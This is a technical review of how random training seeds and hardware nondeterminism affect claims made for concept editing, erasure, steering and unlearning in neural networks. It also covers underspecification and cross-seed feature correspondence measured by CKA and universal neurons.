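# Seed-to-seed variability and what it means for concept editing and erasure claims

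## Random seeds and the claims made for concept edits

Concept editing techniques change how a trained neural network handles one concept, such as a person's gender or the sentiment of a review, while disturbing its other behaviour as little as possible. Researchers use them to make models fairer, to remove knowledge a model should not have, and to study how models work. If deleting the supposed trace of a concept changes the output, the model was presumably relying on that trace. These experiments usually start from a single trained model. Because training involves random choices, a second model trained on the same data with the same procedure can score just as well but work differently inside. An editing result may therefore hold for models trained this way in general, or only for the one that was edited.

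### What a seed fixes

The random choices in training come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence. For a language model, the seed mainly determines the starting values of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for its collection of small language models, which has ten seeds at each of five sizes. Its software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed also produces training sequences that occur in no other run. Other training recipes contain more random steps. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists random alterations of the training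 images and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because the seed does not control the order of every arithmetic operation. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the design of the chip. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) show that adding three numbers, roughly 10.02, 13.16 and 0.2, in two different orders gives two different 32-bit sums, which still differ after rounding to 16 bits. They kept the seed and software version constant and switched on the library's deterministic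 settings, but still got different models from three types of NVIDIA GPU. *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for the PyTorch software library, contains a similar warning. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that even on a single machine, training a small graph network 1,000 times produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Deterministic operations were available, but using them increased the time for a training run from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

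Training amplifies even a discrepancy in the last digit. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier, then changed one weight in its first layer by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow and trained again with everything else the same. After three passes through the data, one model was at 41% accuracy and the other at 31%, though both finished at about 90%. They also varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. Pairs of models that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images, compared with 10.5% for pairs that differed only in unseeded low-level GPU operations. For this network at least, rerunning an old seed under slightly different arithmetic amounts to training with a new seed. A seed therefore identifies a model only together with the hardware and software used to train it, so it is safer to identify a model by its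 saved weights.

### Directions, features and edits

The running example is sentiment, meaning whether a text approves or disapproves of something. When a language model processes a text, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A direction is an arrow in the space of these vectors, and projecting an activation onto it gives a single number.

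Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction on which that number tracks sentiment. Their simplest method takes the average activation on positive adjectives and subtracts the average activation on negative ones:

d = mean(activations on positive words) − mean(activations on negative words)

They also tried four other methods and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the direction from a logistic-regression classifier had a similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 0.73, and a random direction scored below 0.03 against all of them. This is good evidence that the methods find roughly the same direction in GPT-2 small, but all five worked on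 the same weights, so it is no evidence about a GPT-2 small trained from another seed.

A feature is a direction that researchers take to represent something, together with its strength on each input. Some concepts may need several directions, such as one for approval and another for how strongly the writer feels it. All the vectors that one can make by scaling and adding these directions form a subspace.

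A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns features without labelled examples. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list, often tens of thousands long. Researchers then look at the texts on which each feature is active and may find one that is active on praise.

Ablation means removing a feature, direction or component and running the rest of the network without it. To ablate the sentiment direction d, one scales it to a vector u of length 1 and replaces every activation a with a − (a·u)u. This sets the activation's component along u to zero, though some experimenters set it to an average value instead. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

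Concept erasure has a stricter goal. After the edit, nobody should be able to read the concept from the activations, and the model should not be able to use it. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact version of this for linear classifiers, which separate classes with a flat boundary. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, so the method makes the averages for positive and negative reviews equal while changing the activations as little as possible. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) addresses that case and tests erasure by training new classifiers on the erased activations and measuring how well they recover an attribute such as gender.

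Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards some trait. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue an enthusiastic film review while they added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction, and the continuations became more hostile but stayed mostly coherent. The method also applies to other concepts. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) obtains gender steering vectors from the mean difference in activations between versions of a document that differ in gender.

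Unlearning usually changes the weights, often to remove the influence of a set of training examples. Suppose some reviewers withdraw permission to use their film reviews. Ideally, the model would then behave as if those reviews had never been in the training data. Retraining without them achieves this, and Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, treat it as the gold standard, but it typically takes too much compute. Practical methods approximate retraining, and experiments are needed to show how well.

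### Where randomness enters an editing result

How much the 76% figure for the ablated sentiment direction would change on a repeat depends on what exactly is repeated.

The earliest stage is pretraining, the long first training on general text, and its seed affects every later stage. Fine-tuning, a shorter training on a narrower task, has its own seed, which at least changes the order of the data. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) treats these two seeds and the finite set of test examples as separate sources of uncertainty. The pretraining seed probably causes more variation than the fine-tuning seed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed networks at chosen points in training and found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. The gap varied considerably by task, and for some language models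 more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. Still, five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are a poor substitute for five pretraining runs, because all five copies share the same starting point.

Training an SAE introduces another random seed, even when the language model stays fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only the SAE seed, and found that just 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other SAE. A "praise" feature ablated using one SAE may therefore be absent from an SAE trained with a different seed on the same model.

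Some editing algorithms, such as the difference of means and *LEACE*, are formulas, so the same activations always give the same edit, apart from rounding. Many unlearning methods, however, involve random steps. Lanyon and colleagues call the number that controls these steps the unlearning seed, to distinguish it from the training seed of the starting model. Repeating a deterministic method on one trained model gives error bars of zero, but these don't measure how much results vary across trained models.

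The choice of prompts or examples used to build an edit is also random, even when a person makes it by hand rather than with a seed. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. Two laboratories could therefore publish different directions for the same behaviour in the same model, and both edits could work.

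The last stage is sampling, when a finished model produces output. Language models normally draw each next token at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that even a zero temperature and a fixed seed do not guarantee identical text. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added during the computation. The effect can be large in image generators. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) generated 100 images with the model Emu3.5, first singly and then in batches. Repeating either procedure exactly gave bit-identical images, but no batched image matched its single counterpart, and their mean structural similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. An experimenter who runs the unedited model singly and the edited one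 in batches could mistake the difference for an effect of the edit.

Experiments rarely vary all of these at once, so a spread "across seeds" means little until one knows which seed.

### Three claims that one experiment may support

Sellam and colleagues trained the language model BERT 25 times from different seeds to separate the artifact, a particular trained model, from the procedure that made it, which comprises the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. An experiment on one checkpoint supports conclusions about the artifact, but authors and readers often want conclusions about the procedure.

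The claim "this edit works on this model" is about a single trained model, so one training run is enough to support it, given sufficient test examples and sensible controls. A company that deploys one model needs to know whether the edit works on that model, not whether it would work on versions trained from other seeds. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a finding about that model does not need a second training run. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports ablation of a gender direction in one model and steering in two of the four architectures studied, and leaves open whether either direction transfers to the remaining models.

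The claim "this method works on models trained this way" is about a procedure, so testing it means repeating the training run. For each new run, the experimenter has to collect fresh activations, compute a new direction or projection, apply it and measure the result. The edit has to be refitted because it depends on the model's weights. The eraser in *LEACE*, for example, is computed from the mean and covariance of the activations and their covariance with the concept labels, all of which are specific to one set of weights. Nothing in training ties a given activation coordinate in one run to the same coordinate in another.

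Applying the old vector or projection unchanged to a new run is a different experiment, which tests whether the edit transfers. If it doesn't, the method may still be sound, because it could work when refitted to the new run.

Sellam and colleagues describe a paired design that suits the refitting experiment. Each run appears both with and without the intervention, and the experimenter averages the differences within pairs. This largely cancels differences in overall quality between runs, making it possible to tell whether the intervention's effect is reliable or came from the peculiarities of one artifact.

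Successfully refitting a direction in each run does not establish that "this direction is how such models represent the concept." The difference of means returns exactly one vector whenever the two averages differ, so finding a sentiment direction each time is partly a product of the method. That vector might carry nearly everything the model uses for sentiment in one run, but be only one of several components in another. The claim needs evidence that the same structure recurs across runs.

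Researchers disagree about what counts as the same structure in different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which parts of two models can correspond: what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit in the network, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight space or activation space they occupy. Trott tested a simple component, the attention head that attends to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In every size, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps. Their position varied more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. The claim that these models share a previous-token head is therefore true of its timing but only loosely true of its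 position. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test how they affect the output.

Tigges and colleagues make a representational claim of this kind when they write that sentiment is linear "across a range of models". Their results on GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes support the view that language models tend to have some sentiment direction. But they did not compare several seeds of one training recipe, so it remains unknown how much the direction, and the damage from ablating it, would vary from seed to seed.

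An edit that works unchanged in a separately trained model is strong evidence that the two models share structure, because their coordinates are unlikely to match by chance. A failed transfer is much weaker evidence that they don't, because two runs can have the same structure in differently ordered coordinates. An experimenter has to look for a mapping between the coordinates before concluding that the structure is absent.

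## Why equally accurate training runs behave differently

A test score measures how often a model is right on one kind of data, and many different models can be right equally often. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with similar error on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that the experimenter keeps back for testing. These models share an architecture and training data, so something incidental, such as the seed, determines which one training produces.

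A simple example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. In the first weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 12%. The pair a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search.

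When a training procedure is underspecified, some retrained copies of a model have a defect and others don't, although all of them had the same data. Misleading training data is a different problem. For example, some skin-lesion classifiers rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. If the ink helps to predict the labels, every retrained copy should learn to use it.

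### Stress tests on many runs

To look for this in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times with different seeds and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a model reaches its answers. They checked how much the stress-test results varied, whether held-out scores predicted that variation, and whether it reflected systematic differences between the models.

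For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single pretrained checkpoint. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the test photos and ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

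| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photos | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation made the spread in accuracy across ResNet-50 copies about twenty times as wide, and accuracy on ordinary photos did not predict which copies would do well on pixelated ones. Brightness changes and ObjectNet widened the spread much less, but two ResNet-50 copies still gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photos, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones. Part of that increase comes from lower accuracy, since two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. Even so, copies with similar average accuracy can disagree on many individual images.

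The language experiment is closer to concept editing. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model with 20 more, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, they had each model rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two ratings. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the actual percentage of women in each profession. A model that ignores gender here should show no correlation.

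The 100 models performed about equally well on the first task, correlating with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the gender correlation about as much as changing the model type. Accuracy was only weakly related to gender correlation on both tasks. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a single stress-test result describes one checkpoint, not the architecture or the learning algorithm.

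The same pattern has appeared in a more recent model than BERT. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition language model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six seeds. The six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on audiobooks did worst. The seed mattered less when the training data was more varied. At 460 hours, it moved the error gaps between demographic groups more than a change in audio compression did on 23 of 30 measures, compared with only 6 at 960 hours.

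### Language models during pretraining

Pretraining looks much steadier if one considers only average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues evaluated their fifty Pythia runs, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on multiple-choice tests and found that accuracy at each size was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs, both 410M models, fell more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both also had sudden spikes in training loss, so anyone watching the loss curve could have spotted them.

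The individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If models pick each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

They also saw large differences between runs on tests of gender bias, but suspected that these came from the tests, which are small and contain poor items, rather than from the models. The same objection is reasonable for some of the BERT evidence. It explains the pronoun task results less well, because models that shared a pretraining seed tended to have similar gender correlations, and random measurement error would not produce that pattern.

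Benchmark scores can also vary between seeds in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the differences remained substantial when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied.

Accuracy counts only the top answer, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these full distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two runs that assign probabilities p and q to each possible next token s, it is

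KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose one run gives "good" a probability of 0.8 and "bad" 0.2, and another gives each word 0.5. The divergence is then 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of runs, using five seeds of each Pythia size and a text sample of 4,662 tokens.

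They found that the differences between runs change in four phases. Until about step 16, all runs give nearly equal probability to every token, so they differ little. From step 16 to 256 they become more alike, as each learns how common each token is but makes little use of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they start using context, each in its own way, and the divergence rises sharply. After that the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest never do and finish about as far apart as they began. Prediction error falls throughout, so for a while the runs diverge even as they get closer to the true distribution.

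How closely runs agree at the end of training also depends on the word. Runs agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they end up further apart than they started. Sentiment depends heavily on adjectives and verbs, so editing it probably affects predictions on which runs differ more than average. Larger models reconverged faster, which suggests that models well above 410M parameters might agree more closely, but the experiment did not test models that large.

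### Results that fall into two groups

An average divergence doesn't show how the runs are distributed, and on some tasks they form two separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules, one based on the sentence's grammatical structure and the other only on word order. On test sentences where the rules conflict, a model that follows the structural rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. Among 80 seeds of a six-layer model, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

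Suppose seven of ten runs score 100% and three score 0%. The mean is 70%, but every run is at least 30 points away from it. Ten runs that each score 70% have the same mean. It is therefore better to plot the individual runs than to give only a mean and an error bar. Small samples can also miss the failures entirely. If each run has a 70% chance of success, about a third of three-seed experiments (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) will report a perfect score with no variation.

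Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, then continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 models were in the upper group. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough. The loss on the questions also formed clusters, so all-or-nothing marking does not explain the split. The overall training loss, however, had a single smooth peak across the models. These models shared most of their starting weights, so fully independent pretraining runs might split differently.

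In a follow-up study, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest a mechanism. They checked when each Pythia run first solved simple tasks such as completing a repeated string. At 160M and 410M parameters, all ten seeds learned to complete the string, but at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some seeds never did. Runs began to succeed abruptly, when their attention heads learned to pick out the few earlier tokens that mattered. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint on the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. Their main analysis used a single prompt per task, and the timing varied between prompts. Still, ablating such heads should have a large effect in a run that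 has learned the pattern and very little in one that hasn't.

### Which stage the variation comes from

Two recent experiments support the claim that the pretraining seed has the greater influence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a six-layer model with 278 seeds on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing angles, with cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Each model's results were mostly similar across these seeds, except for models near the boundary between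 success and failure.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal activations. When they trained two poor models to reproduce the activations of a good one, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to reproduce its output probabilities instead brought no improvement. Evidence on safety training also supports this. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the success rates of individual jailbreak prompts correlate at 0.984 between models that share a pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds.

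The fine-tuning seed can still change a result noticeably. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary instructions with five seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests that was partly due to random sampling of the answers. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled more unsafe requests than the original, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

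Ginjala and colleagues started all their speech models from identical weights, so initialisation cannot explain the differences between them. Switching off dropout left 78% of the seed-to-seed standard deviation on the main fairness measure, so most of it probably came from data order, though the researchers did not control low-level GPU operations. In pretraining, changing either the starting weights or the data order may cause nearly as much variation as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 for a 300M model when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the combined figure would have been about 0.0105. With five runs per condition these figures are rough, but they fit Summers and Dinneen's finding that a tiny disturbance causes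 nearly as much variation as a new seed.

### From equal scores to edits

Underspecification matters for edits because an edit can expose differences between models that don't show up on ordinary inputs. Suppose two training runs produce sentiment classifiers that label a review positive when a score s is above zero. Both have features f₁, which tracks adjectives, and f₂, which tracks the star rating mentioned in the text. One classifier computes s = f₁ and the other computes s = ½f₁ + ½f₂. If the two features always have the same value in the available reviews, the classifiers give identical outputs. Setting f₁ to zero leaves the first with no information about sentiment, while the second still classifies every review correctly.

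Real runs need not differ like this, since training may favour one solution so strongly that nearly every seed leads to it. Experiments with pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text, have produced both consistent and inconsistent results across runs. With three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 without the extra phase, and gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with it. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that in 154M models, some identical setups led to a gain in one run and a loss in another. The two experiments also used different measures, so model size may not explain why their results differ in consistency.

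Neither result predicts how a particular concept edit will behave, because pre-pretraining changes how a model learns, whereas a concept edit changes a finished model. Equal benchmark scores do not establish whether two runs will respond alike to an intervention, so an experimenter has to apply the edit to both to find out.

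## How far separately trained networks share features

An edit acts on a neuron, a direction or a subspace, so how well it carries over to another training run depends partly on whether that run contains a counterpart. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) named this question in *Convergent Learning*, where they call learning convergent if separately trained networks learn largely the same features. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet with the same architecture but different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. They then compared the networks' neurons layer by layer, counting each convolutional filter as one neuron.

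### Three ways to match neurons

Li and colleagues first looked for one-to-one matches between neurons. They correlated each neuron's activations over the validation images with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network, and chose the one with the highest correlation. Some neurons had a nearly perfect match, but 17% of first-layer neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

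When Li and colleagues also required every neuron to have a different partner, some pairings became much worse. They suggested that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network represents faces with six neurons and another with five, one of the six gets an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks represent faces equally well.

The second comparison allowed for this by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 in the second. The penalty raised the prediction error from 0.17 to 0.24 in the first layer and from 0.37 to 0.39 in the second. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether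 the networks differed there or the fitting procedure had failed.

For the third comparison, Li and colleagues clustered neurons from both networks together, grouping those that predicted each other. Most of the smallest groups in the first layer had one neuron from each network. Some larger groups had four from each, and the two sets of four covered a similar four-dimensional subspace. They concluded that the networks share subspaces but choose different individual directions within them. The sparse predictions support this only for the first two layers, which mostly detect simple patterns such as edges. They don't show how far it holds in the deeper layers, where one would expect to find concepts such as faces.

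### Comparing whole layers

Whether two runs "have the same features" therefore depends on the unit of comparison. A layer with only two neurons shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that in run A, neuron a₁ tracks how approving a review is and a₂ tracks how strongly the writer feels. In run B, the neurons are b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2, which is run A's layer rotated by 45 degrees. Four reviews might give these activations:

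| Review | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Each neuron in run A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in run B, so neither matches one neuron more closely than the other. In a larger layer, the matches can almost disappear. If a rotation evenly mixes 64 uncorrelated, equally variable neurons, every correlation between the old and new neurons is 0.125 in absolute value. But the distance between any two reviews is the same in both runs, so the layers contain the same information in the same arrangement.

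Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, measures this arrangement. Let X and Y be tables of activations from two layers, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, YᵀX has four entries of size √2, so the numerator is 8. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of √8 and the denominator is also 8. CKA is therefore 1, its highest value, although no neuron has kept its partner.

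Because of this difference, ablating a₁ removes approval from run A, but ablating b₁ in run B removes only part of it and damages the other feature too. The approval direction still exists in run B as (b₁ − b₂)/√2, so refitting the edit there would find it, but transferring the edit unchanged from run A would not.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations, because gradient descent from the usual random starting weights is equally likely to produce any rotated version of a layer. They argue that it should not ignore all invertible linear maps, because it would then give the same score to any two layers with at least as many neurons as test inputs, provided their activations were not redundant, whatever the layers had learned. In their experiments, centered kernel alignment (CKA) correctly matched corresponding layers of networks with different starting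 weights, where earlier measures failed.

But a high CKA score can arise without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from several families on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models averaged a CKA of 0.612 with each other, while untrained versions with random weights averaged 0.864. Much of the similarity could therefore come from the transformer architecture. The models differed in size and training data as well as starting weights, so this comparison doesn't measure how similar seeds of one model are. The score also depended heavily on how Usama and Chang measured it. In a separate analysis by difficulty, the same trained models averaged 0.90 on the hardest problems and 0.83 on the easiest.

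Experiments on seeds of a single architecture have found the opposite. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared image classifiers using a similarity score that allows for rotation. Training raised the average score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. Because untrained networks can score higher or lower than trained ones, a CKA value is hard to interpret without an untrained baseline.

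CKA can also be high because two models sort inputs into the same categories. *Dogs aren't Cars* shows that when the test inputs span many categories, agreement about the categories dominates the score and hides disagreement about individual inputs. Among the image models it covers, those with the lowest capacity aligned most closely. Two sentiment models might likewise score high because both separate praise from criticism, even if they arrange the reviews within each group quite differently.

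A high CKA score also doesn't guarantee that a particular concept is present in both runs. Suppose a layer in one run has 768 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and the second run has 767 of them but unrelated noise in place of the last. With enough test inputs, CKA is 767/768, or about 0.999. If the missing direction encoded sentiment, the second run would have no sentiment direction to edit.

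### Neurons that recur

Rotating a representation leaves CKA unchanged, so CKA can't show whether individual neurons matter. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this by rotating layers of a trained image classifier, freezing them and retraining the layers above. If the choice of neurons were arbitrary, the later layers should have learned to undo the rotation. They didn't, and the network lost about as much accuracy as it would have with random weights in the frozen layers. The nonlinear step after each layer acts on neurons one at a time, so the choice of neurons affects what the network can compute.

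Different training runs can still produce different neurons that work equally well. Brown and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match another as closely as possible, and found that pairs of trained networks matched less well than pairs of untrained ones, except at the smallest width. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite in their networks, where training improved the match between neurons too. The experiments used different datasets and architectures, and it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement. Brown and colleagues improved the match by copying the first two blocks of one network into the next and keeping them frozen during training. This method requires training new models, so it doesn't help someone who has to edit existing ones.

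In language models, most neurons lack a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded activations on 100 million tokens for GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron in one model, they averaged its highest correlations with neurons in each of the other four. They then subtracted the same average computed against randomly rotated versions of the other models' layers, and called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) were universal, as were 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M.

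The neurons that did recur were unusually easy to interpret. Some were active on words starting with a particular letter, others just after a comma or in medical texts. They were usually silent but occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. A neuron with a strong match in one seed also tended to have one in the others, so the matches are not just due to chance.

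Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and more than 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. These percentages depend on the threshold, and at 300,000 steps a threshold of 0.4 gives 11.3% while 0.6 gives 2.4%. Nandan and colleagues counted matches with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four, which may be why their figure is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' for the same model size.

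They then set the output of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Ablating all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, reportedly changed very little. This is surprising because it implies that most of a language model's neurons are hardly needed, and it should be replicated before anyone builds on it. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, as Gurnee and colleagues had found, and this alone might explain why removing them does more damage. Comparing them with non-universal neurons of similar weight and activity would help to show whether universality itself matters.

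### Attention heads and kinds of correspondence

Attention heads are larger components than neurons and can correspond across networks in more ways. The table lists Trott's five named kinds of correspondence alongside the evidence from the previous-token heads in the Pythia seeds.

| Correspondence | What has to match | Evidence for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Similar attention patterns; no test of their effect on outputs |
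| Developmental | When it appears in training | Nearly identical curves across seeds |
| Positional | Which layer it is in | Some variation between seeds |
| Relational | Which components it works with | No data |
| Configurational | Which region of weight or activation space it occupies | No data |

Trott gave each model ten English stories and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token, then tracked the highest share in each model over training. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Previous-token heads developed slightly earlier in larger models and attended more strongly to the preceding token.

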